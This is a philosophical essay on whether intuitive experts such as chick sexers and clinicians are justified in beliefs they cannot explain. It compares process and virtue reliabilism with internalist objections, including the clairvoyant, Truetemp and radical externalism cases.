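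Clinicians often do worse than simple formulas. In a 1970 study, Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to decide from personality test results whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He then built a statistical model of each clinician's judgments. On new cases, the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because people are inconsistent. A later analysis covered 136 comparisons between human judgments and formulas, mostly in psychology and medicine. The formulas did better in 63 and the humans in 8, with no difference in the other 65. But clinicians could do worse than a formula and still be reliable, if most of their judgments are right.

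Confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. As a psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how well each would do. Results from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, yet he felt just as sure about each new candidate. Kahneman and Klein conclude that no inner sign distinguishes correct intuitions from mistaken ones. If they are right, an expert who has never learned how her judgments turned out can't tell from her confidence alone that she is reliable.

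People can also be quite wrong about what has influenced them. If researchers first ask whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000, people estimate a much higher average than if the first question mentions $30,000. Yet they confidently deny that the number affected them. This is another case in which people notice something but not its effect on their judgment.

Even feedback can mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about an early twentieth-century physician who often had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and he didn't wash his hands between patients. His hunches came true because he was spreading the disease, but he would have had every reason to think himself an expert.

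A more common problem is that a good record in one task may be weak evidence of skill in another. Auditors who are good at checking money owed to a company may be much worse at spotting fraud. A financial analyst may be able to tell which companies will do well, but not which shares are underpriced. So an informed expert needs to know which of her judgments her record covers. Weather forecasters and engineers often seem to know this, and typically refuse to give opinions outside their own area. Kahneman and Klein think this is partly because people in these professions get clear feedback and suffer direct consequences when they are wrong.

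### How much do skilled people reflect?

Experts also think about what their intuitions tell them. A fire commander may recognize at once what kind of fire it is and what to do, but then imagine carrying out the plan to see whether it would work. If he finds a problem, he changes the plan or considers the next one that occurs to him. Deliberation matters more when experts lack relevant experience. Klein and colleagues studied a fire at an oil pumping station that was unlike anything the local firefighters had dealt with and took almost a week to contain. Many decisions there took much longer, and the firefighters often discussed the options as a group before deciding.

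Researchers do not dispute that strong chess players also think ahead, but they disagree about how much of the players' skill this explains. Dennis Holding criticized Chase and Simon's pattern-recognition theory and emphasized the search through possible moves more than they did. *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible* defends the theory by arguing that pattern recognition could supply mechanisms that Holding's account of search lacks.

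Even chick sexers, who look at each bird for only half a second, have to watch for bad reasoning. All the sexers whom Biederman and Shiffrar interviewed said they resisted the temptation to assume that the remaining doubtful chicks in a tray were female when it had already produced many more males than females. If they doubted their judgments, they sorted the whole batch again. They sometimes showed an ambiguous chick to a colleague, and if the two disagreed, they cut it open to determine its sex. Four of the five said they couldn't talk or think about anything else while sexing a chick, although they could listen to music.

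Bird-watchers are cautious too. Horsey reports that they generally want some independent check on an identification based on jizz, and gives an example of why. Some bird-watchers saw a distant wading bird whose overall look none of them recognized, and word spread until a crowd gathered. When the bird came closer, they saw that it belonged to a very common species and had lost its tail.

This kind of reflection helps the expert decide when to trust her impression and when to look again, but it usually doesn't reveal the cue. Internalists can argue that an expert who checks her work this way has accessible evidence for the judgments that pass, because she knows something about when she goes wrong. Externalists can reply that checking only catches mistakes, and that her reliable eye justifies the judgments she never needed to check. The studies don't settle this, because both sides can accept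 all the findings about how experts work.

### Which of the three experts do real ones resemble?

Chick sexers were informed experts, since their pay depended on their results. Many nurses and fire commanders are probably informed to a lesser degree. They find out what happened to the infant or the building, but nobody counts their successes and failures as carefully as a hatchery does. If Kahneman and Klein are right that skill depends on good feedback, naive experts should be rare among professionals. A professional is more likely to be naive about a task that her usual feedback doesn't cover, but she is also less likely to be good at it.

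Naive experts may be common outside the professions. Kahneman and Klein compare a nurse who recognizes that an infant is ill with a small child who can tell a dog from a cat but can't say how. Adults have probably corrected the child many times, but she hasn't kept count and may be too young to think about her reliability. If she is justified in believing that an animal is a dog, her track record doesn't seem to be the reason. But the animal looks like a dog to her, so an internalist can still ask whether that appearance justifies her belief.

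None of these studies found a blank expert. The sexers saw the bead, the firefighter felt the heat, and the nurses could see how the baby looked. There is also some reason to think blank experts would be unusual. Horsey cites experiments suggesting that people can learn a pattern without realizing it, but only if they pay attention to its features. An expert who learned this way would usually be able to see or hear the cue, even if she didn't know it was guiding her. This doesn't rule out a blank expert, because someone might attend to the right part of the chick and still not consciously see any difference.

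## How do reliabilists explain the expert's justification?

The studies of real experts don't settle how much an expert can learn by reflection about what guides her. Process reliabilists don't need an answer, because on their theory her belief is justified if her way of judging usually leads to the truth, however much or little she can discover about it.

### Applying process reliabilism to the chick sexer

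A reliabilist first has to identify the process that produced the belief. A naive sexer who sees that a chick looks male and believes that it is doesn't infer this from her other beliefs. In *How to Be a Reliabilist*, Kelp explains that Goldman calls such processes "belief-independent" and requires them to be reliable without qualification. An informed expert may use the same process, or she may infer the chick's sex partly from her track record, in which case her premises must also be justified.

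Reliabilists also have to decide which cases count, since a chick sexer may be excellent with live day-old chicks in good light and hopeless with ducklings. *Beyond transparency* (2025) adopts William Alston's definition of a reliable instrument as one that "would usually deliver favorable results over an appropriate range of cases". On this definition reliability is a propensity, so a beginner who guesses right ten times in a row isn't reliable, while a well-trained sexer is reliable before she has judged any chicks at work. Goldman left open whether reliability is such a propensity or the proportion of true beliefs among those a process actually produces.

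The last step is to estimate how many of the sexer's beliefs within that range are true. If the figure is 95% or more, she passes any threshold that reliabilists are likely to set. Unless she has a defeater, such as good evidence that she is bad at the job, her belief is justified. The naive expert therefore passes, and so does the blank expert, to whom male and female chicks look the same. (So does a reliable clairvoyant, which many philosophers count against the theory.)

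### The generality problem

The first step is difficult because a particular belief comes from a single event in the sexer's mind, and a single event has no success rate. To get a rate, a reliabilist has to treat the event as an instance of some type of process, but it belongs to many types at once. The sexer is using her eyes, sexing a chick by looking at it, and judging that a chick is male because its bead looks convex. She may also be sexing a chick of a rare and difficult kind. Even professionals make more mistakes with these chicks, so the last description may give a much lower rate than the others.

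Ernest Sosa, a leading virtue reliabilist, describes the generality problem in *Reliabilism and intellectual virtue* as the difficulty of avoiding types of process that are too specific or too generic. If each type is so specific that it only ever produces one belief, any type that produces a true belief is perfectly reliable, and every true belief would be justified, including lucky guesses. But if the type is as generic as "perception", a glimpse through fog would justify a belief as well as a long look in daylight does.

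An example shows how much can depend on the choice. Suppose a clinician can tell by looking at patients whether they have a certain illness, though she can't say how. She detects 95% of the ill patients and correctly clears 95% of the healthy ones. She sees 10,000 patients, of whom 100 are ill.

| | Patients who are ill | Patients who are healthy | Total | Share of judgments that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
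| She judges "ill" | 95 | 495 | 590 | 16% |
| She judges "healthy" | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 | 99.9% |
| All judgments | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 | 95% |

The expert is right about 95% of her patients. But when she judges that someone is ill, she is right only 16% of the time, because so few of her patients are ill that the healthy people she misjudges far outnumber them. If her process is "judging whether a patient is ill", it is highly reliable, and her belief that this patient is ill is justified. If it is "judging that a patient is ill because of how he looks", most of the beliefs it produces are false, and her belief isn't justified.

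### Which figure should a reliabilist use?

Overall accuracy is a poor guide, since it can be high simply because the illness is rare. A colleague who declared every patient healthy without looking would be right about 9,900 of them, or 99%, and so would be more accurate than the clinician without detecting a single case.

The 16% figure fits better with reliabilists' stated reason for caring about reliability, which is that a justified belief should be likely to be true. A patient the clinician judges to be ill is still probably healthy. This way of describing the process also doesn't seem artificial, because the patients she judges to be ill look different to her from the others, so her positive and negative judgments start from different inputs. A reliabilist who uses the 16% figure can say that her negative judgments are justified and her positive ones are not.

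Her positive judgments would still be useful, because they pick out people whose chance of being ill is 16%, compared with 1% for patients in general. She might well be justified in believing that such a patient needs a test, but not that he is ill.

Another answer is that reliability depends on the conditions in which she works. If the clinician moved to a ward where half of the patients had the illness, 95% of her positive judgments would be right, even though her skill had not changed. They would be right more often than wrong wherever more than 5% of patients were ill.

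Kelp uses a similar case against process reliabilism. Edible chanterelles and poisonous jack-o'-lantern mushrooms look alike and grow together in most places, so judging by look that a mushroom is edible is unreliable. But one remote island has no jack-o'-lanterns. Kelp thinks an islander who has never left is justified in believing from its look that a chanterelle is edible, even though the same process usually fails elsewhere. If jack-o'-lanterns grew only on the island, the islander's belief would be unjustified even though the process usually succeeded elsewhere. Kelp concludes that we should ask how reliable this person is in these conditions, not how reliable the process is across the world.

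That seems right, but part of the problem remains, because a reliabilist still has to say which conditions count. The clinician's conditions might be those of her clinic, her city, or this week in the middle of an epidemic, and the illness may be more common in some of these than in others.

If the clinician knows how rare the illness is, Goldman's condition about defeaters implies that her belief isn't justified, whichever process produced it. She could work out that most of her positive judgments are wrong, and if she did, she would give up the belief. The problem remains for a clinician who doesn't know how common the illness is.

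Being an informed expert doesn't automatically help. Suppose she knows only that 95% of her judgments have been right, and infers that this patient is 95% likely to be ill. Her premise is true and well supported, but the inference is bad. She needs to know how often she has been right *when she judged that someone was ill*. This difference matters a great deal for a nurse looking out for a rare bowel disease, but it hardly matters in chick sexing, because about half of all chicks are male. A sexer who correctly identifies 95% of the males and 95% of the females will also be right in about 95% of her "male" judgments.

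Some reliabilists reply that the generality problem isn't specific to their theory. Kelp reports that Juan Comesaña and Michael Bishop have argued that every theory of justified belief faces it, and he adds that it arises for skilled performance generally. An archer's shot is an instance of shooting, of shooting with a bow, and of many other types, yet we have little trouble telling who can hit a target. We can also find out who can recognize apples or BMWs without first describing the exact process they use.

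This is a fair reply to the claim that the generality problem makes reliabilism unusable. It helps less with the clinician's case, because we already know how well she performs. She is good at telling ill people from healthy ones, but her positive judgments are usually wrong. We still need to know which of these facts determines whether she is justified.

### What does virtue reliabilism add?

Virtue reliabilists hold that the reliability has to belong to the believer. Sosa's *Reliabilism and intellectual virtue* defines an intellectual virtue as a competence by which someone would mostly reach the truth and avoid error in a certain field under certain conditions. For example, most people can tell whether an object at arm's length in good light is green or square, but not whether it has a thousand sides. They can do this because of their environment and their inner nature, including their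 eyes and brain.

Sosa later compared believing to archery, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology* explains. A shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it shows the archer's competence, and apt if it is accurate because it is adroit. Likewise, a belief is accurate if it is true, adroit if it comes from intellectual competence, and apt if it is true because it is competent. Sosa identifies knowledge with apt belief. This explains why Smith didn't know that someone in the office owned a Ford. He reasoned competently, but his belief was true because of Brown's car, not because of Smith's competence.

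Virtue reliabilists usually identify justified belief with competent belief. On this view, a naive sexer's belief that a chick is male is justified, and if it is true because of her competence, she also knows it. The theory still has to account for the clinician. When she correctly judges that a patient is ill, her ability to detect the illness seems to explain why she is right. If it does, the theory implies that she knows the patient is ill, even though five out of six of her judgments that a patient is ill are wrong.

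Philosophers disagree about a similar case, in which Henry drives through a district full of fake barns and happens to look at the only real one. Duncan Pritchard objects that Sosa's account wrongly counts Henry as knowing that it is a barn. Others think Henry does know, and in experiments non-philosophers overwhelmingly agree with them. But Henry's case differs from the clinician's because his eyesight is reliable in ordinary districts, where he would not normally encounter fake barns, while her false alarms are part of her everyday work.

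Sosa also distinguishes animal knowledge from reflective knowledge. Animal knowledge needs only a competence that leads to the truth. Sosa imagines an infant or an animal that senses nearby food, almost as a thermometer registers heat, with no wider understanding of food or of how it senses food. Reflective knowledge also requires the belief to fit into the believer's view of herself and her abilities.

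The naive expert has animal knowledge. The informed expert can also have reflective knowledge, since she can attribute her belief to an ability, explain how she acquired that ability in training, and give a reason to rely on it. In *Reliabilism and intellectual virtue* Sosa reserves the word "justification" for this reflective support, so in his terms the naive expert may have knowledge without justification. This brings Sosa closer to the internalists than the archery comparison suggests.

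John Greco puts more weight on whether a person deserves credit for being right. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology*, Greco thinks a person knows something when she believes the truth because she believes out of intellectual virtue. Her belief must be objectively justified, meaning that one of her reliable abilities produced it, and this must be an important part of why she is right. It must also be subjectively justified, which for Greco means that it comes from the dispositions she displays when she is trying to believe what is true.

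Greco's subjective justification is easier to have than Sosa's reflective knowledge. A naive chick sexer who looks carefully and wants to get the answer right can have it without any view about her own reliability. An informed expert's record gives her further evidence, but she doesn't need it to earn credit for being right. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that traditional internalists will find this unsatisfying, because it lets someone know something without having any good reason to think it true.

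### Why the ability needs a history

Kelp argues that even being disposed to succeed isn't enough for an ability. Suppose a man shoots arrows only when he sees a sculpture by his favourite artist, and always shoots straight up. The only such sculpture left stands at a shooting range where hidden helpers make every arrow shot straight up hit the target. He hits it every time, but he isn't a good archer.

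Kelp thinks he lacks the right history. A genuine ability must have been tuned to success by learning or natural selection, or the person must have found out that her method works. An ordinary archer adjusts her shooting in response to hits, misses and a coach's advice. A sexer who practises on live birds while an expert checks the results learns in much the same way, so she has a genuine ability even if she later forgets how well she did. A blank expert who went through the same training would also have a genuine ability, but an expert who woke up with the skill would not.

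Kelp ties an ability to the conditions in which a person acquired it, so the person can still use it in bad conditions. Kelp uses this to explain how someone who has recently become a brain in a vat can keep forming justified beliefs. Now suppose the clinician learned to recognize the illness on a ward where half of the patients had it. On this view, she is still using a genuine ability at the clinic where the illness is rare, so her positive judgments there are justified even though only 16% are right. If she had learned at the clinic, her training would not have given her an ability to reach true positive judgments there. It is odd that two clinicians who make the same judgments about the same patients could differ in whether those judgments are justified. But anyone who thinks that the brain in the vat is justified already accepts that a good way of forming beliefs can justify them in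 a place where it fails.

### Why is reflective knowledge better?

Most people would say that the informed expert is in a better position than the naive one. Sosa tries to explain this with the archery comparison. He first described reflective knowledge as an apt belief that the believer aptly recognizes as apt. But someone could recognize this without it affecting what she believes, so he later required the recognition to guide her. Similarly, a good basketball player can score and can also judge whether she is close enough to the basket to try. The chick sexers who showed a colleague the birds they were unsure about were using this kind of competence.

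Sylvan, in *Can Performance Epistemology Explain Higher Epistemic Value?*, objects that good self-assessment doesn't generally make a performance better. In Sylvan's example, Dave was a professional skateboarder as a teenager but hasn't been on a board for fifteen years. His friends bet him $50 that he can't do one of his old tricks as well as he used to, and if he fails he must buy them all a dinner he can't afford. He has every reason to worry that he has lost the skill, but he is confident, tries the trick and does it perfectly. His decision was foolish, but that didn't make the trick any worse. If beliefs are like tricks, then a chick sexer's lack of good reason to trust her eye doesn't make her correct belief any worse.

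Sosa replies by separating what someone does from her attempt or aim in doing it, and argues that good judgment about risk improves the attempt or aim. A tennis player, for example, should choose shots she is likely to make. Sylvan answers that a badly chosen tennis shot is usually one the player isn't reliable enough to make, so the example doesn't show that her beliefs about her reliability matter. Dave, by contrast, was reliable enough. Sosa has also suggested treating some beliefs as policies, and Sylvan agrees that a policy is better if it responds to the evidence a person has. But we mean a different kind of merit when we call a shot skilful, so the comparison with archery no longer explains what makes the policy better.

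Sylvan also objects that Sosa's theory would attribute the higher kind of knowledge to someone negligent. She could have an accurate sense of when her judgments are reliable, but no reason to trust that sense, and could ignore misleading evidence that it has failed. The theory would also attribute this knowledge to a naive sexer who somehow always knew which chicks to set aside, even though he was negligent in the same way.

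The objection shows that virtue reliabilists have trouble explaining what the informed expert has that the naive expert doesn't. An internalist has a simple explanation, which is that the informed expert has a good reason for her belief. But the objection does not show that the naive expert lacks knowledge or justification.

### Are epistemic competences skills?

Horst, in *Is Epistemic Competence a Skill?*, questions the comparison between epistemic competence and skill. A skilled person can see what her skill requires and decide not to do it. If your chess opponent is a sore loser, you may pass up the winning move to avoid a scene, and you are no worse a player. Believing doesn't allow the same choice. On the night of the 2016 US presidential election, someone who had expected Hillary Clinton to win saw more and more evidence that Donald Trump had won. She couldn't competently put off believing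 it until morning to have one more pleasant evening.

Horst concludes that competent believers respond to evidence whether or not they want to know the truth at the time. In this respect epistemic competence resembles a moral virtue. A kind person who sees that someone needs help doesn't need a separate desire to practise kindness. Horst grants that we can decide whether to look into a question, but points out that once we come across sufficient evidence we normally believe what it supports, even if we have lost interest in the question.

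The chick sexer shows the difference. She could drop a male chick into the box for females in return for a bribe, and this would not cast doubt on her skill at sorting. But if she could see that the chick was male, no bribe would make her believe it was female.

Sosa has a partial reply, because he means the archery model to cover unintentional performances too, such as the beating of a heart. A belief might be one of these. But if it is, we can learn less about belief than it seems from the examples of archers and basketball players, who choose their shots.

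Horst's argument is compatible with much of virtue reliabilism. Justification could still come from exercising a competence, even if the competence isn't a skill. Horst also takes no position on whether evidence has to be internal. If the shape of the chick's bead is itself evidence, the naive expert may be responding to it as she should. If only what she is aware of counts as evidence, we have to ask how the chick looks to her.

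### Is justification a kind of know-how?

We naturally say that a chick sexer knows how to tell males from females, even if she can't explain how. Silva (2016), in *Knowing How to Put Knowledge First in the Theory of Justification*, builds a theory of justification on this sort of know-how. On this theory, roughly, a belief is justified if the believer forms it by exercising her knowledge of how to acquire knowledge.

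For a belief to be justified, Silva's final account requires only that the believer use a method by which she knows how to acquire knowledge of *some* things. Requiring her to know how to find out the very thing she believes, in her actual circumstances, would rule out justified false beliefs, since nobody can find out something that isn't so. Silva therefore allows the know-how to concern other circumstances, just as a pilot in a flight simulator uses her knowledge of how to fly a plane. But some falsehoods could not be true in any circumstances. The logician Gottlob Frege seems to have been justified in accepting an axiom that turned out to be contradictory. He meets the final requirement because he used a method by which he knew how to acquire knowledge of other logical truths.

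Justification also depends on what the believer has reason to think about her circumstances. If you remembered that scientists had broken into your home and started to turn you into a brain in a vat, you might go on forming beliefs from your experiences in the usual way, but they would no longer be justified. Silva objects that Kelp's theory implies they would still be justified. However, Kelp expressly sets defeaters aside in *How to Be a Reliabilist*, so he could add a condition to deal with them.

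Silva leaves open how strong this condition should be, and whether the naive expert is justified depends on it. On a weaker version, the believer must only lack adequate reason to think that she is in the wrong circumstances for her method. The naive expert meets this condition, so she is justified. On a stronger version, the believer must have adequate reason to think that she is in the right circumstances. An informed expert can meet this by pointing to her record with similar chicks, but a naive expert may have nothing to point to. Silva's theory neatly explains how a person who can't state her method could be justified, but it doesn't settle whether she also needs a reason to trust the method, which is what internalists and externalists disagree about.

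### Should experts try to be reliable?

Ahlstrom-Vij, a reliabilist, argues that people who try to form their beliefs in the most reliable way will often become less reliable. If that is right, it may not be true that we should all try to do this, even if reliability is what justifies beliefs.

Someone who wants to be reliable has to follow rules of thumb, such as deferring to recognized experts. A reliabilist regards these only as means to the truth, so she will drop one whenever she thinks she can do better without it. But people are too quick to think this. Ahlstrom-Vij's main evidence is that people often overrule simple formulas, even though such formulas often outperform clinicians and also outperform experts at predicting repeat offending and loan defaults.

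People should sometimes overrule a formula. Paul Meehl imagined one that accurately predicts whether someone will go to the cinema this week. Anyone who learned that this person had just broken a leg should ignore the prediction. But people see such exceptions far more often than they occur. Winston Sieck and Hal Arkes found that people overrule formulas because they are overconfident that they can do better.

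The same thing happens in simpler tasks. If a light flashes green 75% of the time and red the rest, rats choose green every time and are right 75% of the time. People tend to guess green on about 75% of trials and red on the others, so they are right only 62.5% of the time if they can't tell which colour is coming.

A reliabilist who learns about these results may still not stick to the formula. Ahlstrom-Vij argues that people often can't help thinking they will do better, even when they know the formula is reliable. Trying harder doesn't reliably help either. Colin Camerer and Robin Hogarth reviewed research on financial incentives and found that incentives sometimes improve performance but often don't. Feedback can reduce overconfidence, but the method that worked required people to estimate how accurate their confidence was, study graphs of how accurate it had really been, and then answer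 questions about the graphs. Few people get feedback like this outside an experiment.

Another objection is that reliabilism defines justification without requiring anyone to pursue it. Ahlstrom-Vij accepts that the definition alone creates no such requirement, but argues that people become reliabilists because they value true belief, which also gives them a reason to seek more of it. It is also not enough to reply that overconfidence can lead people to break any rule, because a reliabilist who wrongly abandons a reliable rule ends up further from the truth, while someone who abandons a rule meant only to make her beliefs more coherent may not.

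Ahlstrom-Vij concludes that most people would do better to treat some reliable heuristics as basic rules and follow them for their own sake. In Ahlstrom-Vij's view, only an "enlightened few", who know enough to be realistic about their own abilities, should think in reliabilist terms, and they shouldn't advertise the theory widely. Ahlstrom-Vij defends this secrecy by comparing it to teaching students a simplified account that more of them will understand.

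The evidence supports the warning better than it supports hiding the theory. None of the studies compared people who accept reliabilism with people who don't. They show that people in general overrule good formulas, and presumably few of the participants had heard of reliabilism. It is also unclear whether hiding the theory would make anyone less confident.

Even if Ahlstrom-Vij is right, reliabilism could still be true. A theory of what makes beliefs justified doesn't have to be a good guide to forming them, just as a golfer may putt worse if she thinks about the mechanics of her swing. But telling experts simply to trust whatever seems most reliable to them would be a mistake. The clinician who knows she is right about 95% of her patients might ignore a formula that accounts for how rare the illness is, and keep telling healthy people they are ill.

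## Must the expert and the clairvoyant get the same verdict?

Process reliabilism counts the naive expert's belief as justified, but it also counts as justified some beliefs that look much worse. In the best-known example, which BonJour published in 1980, Norman is a completely reliable clairvoyant about certain subjects. He has no evidence for or against the possibility of clairvoyance, or for or against his having it. One day he comes to believe that the President is in New York City. The belief is true and comes from his clairvoyance, but he has no other evidence about where the President is.

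BonJour calls Norman irrational and irresponsible, and therefore unjustified. Someone who knew about Norman's clairvoyance could see that he was not right by accident. But to Norman the belief is just a hunch, and BonJour thinks we should judge him from his own point of view.

In Keith Lehrer's 1990 example, a surgeon puts a tiny device in Mr Truetemp's head that measures the temperature and makes him think of it. Truetemp has no idea that the device is there. He is slightly puzzled that he thinks about the temperature so much, but the device also makes him accept these thoughts without reflecting, and he never checks a thermometer. He now thinks, correctly, that it is 104 degrees, but Lehrer thinks he surely doesn't know it.

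Like the virtuoso expert, Norman and Truetemp are reliable and can't say what their beliefs rest on. If reliability is enough to justify her belief, it seems to be enough to justify theirs. If their lack of access makes their beliefs unjustified, hers seems to be unjustified too.

How closely the cases match depends on which expert we choose. An informed expert has her track record, which neither man has. A naive expert lacks one but can at least see that the chick looks male. Srinivasan (2020), in *Radical Externalism*, suggests we imagine Norman's beliefs popping into his head, with no vision of the President in New York. Norman then has even less to go on than the naive expert and is most like the blank expert.

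| | What does the person experience? | Where did the ability come from? | Is there a reason to distrust it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive sexer | The chick looks male | Training, though she has forgotten her results | No |
| Blank sexer | Male and female chicks seem exactly alike | Training, though she has forgotten her results | Perhaps, since her beliefs come from nowhere as far as she can tell |
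| Norman | Nothing but the belief itself | Unknown | BonJour says not |
| Truetemp | Frequent thoughts about the temperature | Surgery | Perhaps, since the thoughts puzzle him |

### Do people agree about Truetemp?

Most people seem to agree with Lehrer, but not overwhelmingly. In 2001 Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich published a survey of students that included a version of the case. A falling rock rewires a man's brain so that he always judges the temperature correctly, though he doesn't know this has happened. When asked whether he really knows the temperature or only believes it, about 68% of the Western students and 88% of the East Asian students said he only believes it. But the East Asian group had just 25 members, and Hamid Seyedsayamdost did not find the cultural difference when he repeated the survey in 2015.

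People's answers also depend on what they have just read. In a study published in 2008, Stacey Swain, Joshua Alexander and Weinberg asked students how far they agreed that the man in the Truetemp case knows the temperature. Some students had first read about a chemist who learned a fact from a leading journal, and others about someone who trusts a "special feeling" about how a coin will land. Those who had read about the coin were more willing to say that the man knows. Jennifer Wright later found that answers about Truetemp shifted in this way while answers about the chemist and the coin stayed stable.

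These results make Truetemp a less secure counterexample than Lehrer assumed. They don't help reliabilists much, though, because if every reliably formed true belief is knowledge, Truetemp should be a clear case of knowledge. The surveys asked about knowledge rather than justification, and someone might think that Truetemp is justified but doesn't know.

Goldman feels that Truetemp lacks knowledge, but he doesn't think this refutes reliabilism. Nagel reports in *Knowledge and Reliability* (2012) that Goldman suggests we judge a belief by comparing how it was formed with familiar examples of good and bad thinking. Truetemp's thinking is closest to perception, but it fails to match because he doesn't feel the heat. On Goldman's account, we therefore judge him negatively even though he has the reliability that matters. Nagel objects that a failure to match any familiar example would explain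 why we had no reaction to Truetemp, but not why we have a negative one.

Nagel's alternative explanation is that Truetemp, as we naturally imagine him, isn't reliable. The device makes him think of a temperature, such as 104 degrees, but he believes that it is 104 degrees only once he accepts the thought. Accepting puzzling thoughts without question is a bad way to form beliefs, even if the thoughts happen to be accurate, because he would presumably accept inaccurate ones just as readily.

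Lehrer could reply that the device makes Truetemp accept only the thoughts it produces, so the whole process is reliable. Nagel grants that we can read the story this way, with some effort. But we then have to imagine someone who forms beliefs without any self-consciousness, and because we find that hard to do, our reactions to him are poor evidence.

### Are both justified?

Some externalists accept that Norman is justified. Sven Bernecker argues that we resist this only because we assume that clairvoyance isn't reliable. He thinks that if it existed and proved reliable, we would have no reason to deny that clairvoyants have knowledge.

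Egeland (2020), in *The Problem with Trusting Unfamiliar Faculties*, defends the internalist verdict. A faculty is unfamiliar when a person doesn't know that he has it or why the beliefs it gives him should be true. Egeland argues that neither Norman nor Truetemp is justified, and that the best explanation is that people must have access to whatever justifies their beliefs. A prejudice against clairvoyance wouldn't explain our reaction to Truetemp, whose beliefs come from an implant. Bernecker could object that we can't trust our reactions to faculties that don't exist, but he would then need to explain why we can trust our reactions to brains in vats, which don't exist either.

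Bernecker's argument has another weakness. If clairvoyance had *proved itself* reliable, people would have evidence that it works. Bernecker's clairvoyants are therefore more like the informed expert than like Norman, who has no such evidence.

Srinivasan makes a better case for the externalist verdict by describing people who resemble those in the internalists' examples but seem justified. Nour, a young British woman of Arab descent, has dinner at a friend's house. The friend's father is polite and generous, but she leaves convinced that he is racist against Arabs. She goes over the evening and can't find anything to support this, but she "just knows". He is in fact racist, and she has subconsciously picked up subtle cues in his behaviour, to which she is reliably sensitive. Srinivasan thinks that Nour's belief is justified, and that she would lose knowledge if she gave it up.

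Charles, who comes from a working-class family, has just become a fellow of an Oxford college. One fellow is surprised that he is "so well-spoken" for someone who went to a state school, and others call him "Chavvy Charles". He is good at recognizing classism, and he complains to the Master, who is also from a working-class background and whose judgment he has trusted. The Master assures him that these incidents are harmless fun and that he is being too sensitive. Charles still believes that the college is classist. He is right, but he has never heard of the idea that working-class people can absorb the attitudes of the class above them, so he can't explain why the Master is wrong. Srinivasan thinks that Charles too is justified and has knowledge.

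According to Srinivasan, Nour matches Norman. Both have a reliable sensitivity that they don't know about, and neither can find any grounds for the belief. Charles matches Mary, who sees a red sculpture in a gallery. An assistant tells her that it only looks red because of a hidden red light. The assistant is lying as part of an artistic hoax, but Mary has no reason to suspect this and simply ignores what she hears. Most philosophers think that her belief is no longer justified, and many externalists have added conditions to their theories to get this result. (A third case, about a woman called Radha who believes that she deserves her husband's violence, matches the brain in a vat.)

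If the cases match, an internalist who denies that Norman's belief is justified must also deny that Nour's is. Srinivasan says the internalist must either find a relevant difference between the cases or explain why we shouldn't trust our reaction to Nour. An externalist must likewise explain why so many people judge Norman harshly.

Srinivasan's explanation is that Nour and Charles live under "bad ideology", meaning widespread false beliefs that help keep oppression going. When we think about people in this situation, we care less about whether they have been careful and more about whether they can see through the ideology. That depends partly on their place in society and what they have learned from others, neither of which they can discover by reflecting harder.

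An internalist might say that our political sympathies distort our judgment. To test this, Srinivasan, who thinks abortion is permissible, imagines a world in which it is wrong. Thomas lives there among people who all defend abortion and tell him that his doubts come from a hatred of women, but he is sensitive to the moral truth. Srinivasan feels strongly that Thomas is justified in believing that abortion is wrong, even though this conclusion is politically unwelcome. This is some evidence against political bias, but it comes from one philosopher who had already worked out the theory. Srinivasan also notes that ethical feelings may affect our reactions to the traditional cases. In one study, people with more empathy were more willing to call beliefs justified in sceptical scenarios.

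Politics doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. In the blog post *Srinivasan's "radical externalism"*, Schwarz changes the story so that the host has Asperger's syndrome instead of being racist. Nour has a brother with Asperger's, which has made her sensitive to the signs, though she can't say what they are. Schwarz thinks her belief about the host is still justified. If so, we may judge Nour more favourably than Norman simply because it isn't strange to pick up on someone's behaviour without being able to say how.

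Schwarz also doubts that Charles is like Mary, since the new testimony should affect them differently. Suppose Mary knows that about one in a thousand things that look red are really white and under red light. She starts out 99.9% confident that the sculpture is red. Now suppose gallery assistants would say that it is white 90% of the time if it were white, but only 0.1% of the time if it were red. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, then gives

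$$P(\text{red} \mid \text{testimony}) = \frac{0.999 \times 0.001}{0.999 \times 0.001 + 0.001 \times 0.9} \approx 0.53.$$

She should now think it only slightly more likely than not that the sculpture is red.

Suppose Charles is also 99.9% confident after the incidents. The Master told him beforehand that the college would welcome him, and Charles now thinks the Master was wrong. He can expect the Master to keep defending the college whatever it is like. Suppose the Master would certainly say the incidents were harmless if they were, and would say so 90% of the time if they weren't. Hearing him say so would then lower Charles's confidence only to about 99.89%.

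So Charles may have accessible grounds for standing firm. But the calculation assumes that he should have been 99.9% confident initially, and the Master questions that assumption by telling him that he misreads such incidents. If Charles has good reason to trust the Master's judgment about this, he should lower his confidence much further. Schwarz shows that an internalist can defend Charles, but only if we fill in the story in a certain way.

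### What if Nour has no idea that she is good at this?

In the draft reply *Radical Internalism*, Johnson King (2020) shares Srinivasan's political outlook but rejects her externalist conclusion. Real situations usually involve more than one kind of prejudice. For example, Alice, a white woman, senses that her colleague Liam, a black man, talks to her dismissively because she is a woman. Liam replies that white women often see black men as aggressive however they behave, and he reminds her of times when he was clearly gracious. Suppose Alice ignores all this because she is certain that things are as they seem to her.

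Johnson King thinks Alice's belief is then poorly justified, even if Liam really is sexist and she is reliably detecting it. This is a good counterexample to the idea that we side with externalists whenever a case involves oppression. But it doesn't refute every externalist, because some would say that trusting a gut feeling and dismissing all criticism is an unreliable way of forming beliefs.

The reply to Nour's case is a dilemma. People who often face prejudice usually have some idea that they are good at noticing it. If Nour has some idea of this, she has an accessible reason to trust her impression, and internalists can agree that she is justified. If she doesn't, and the thought that her host is racist just pops into her head, it is hard to see why she believes it. Johnson King thinks her belief would then not be very well justified.

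The same dilemma applies to virtuoso experts. When we imagine a chicken sexer, we tend to assume that she knows she is good at her job, and we may keep assuming it even when the story says she has no such information. But the dilemma doesn't prove that an expert with no idea of her reliability is unjustified, since Srinivasan considers a version of Nour who also lacks this information and still finds her justified.

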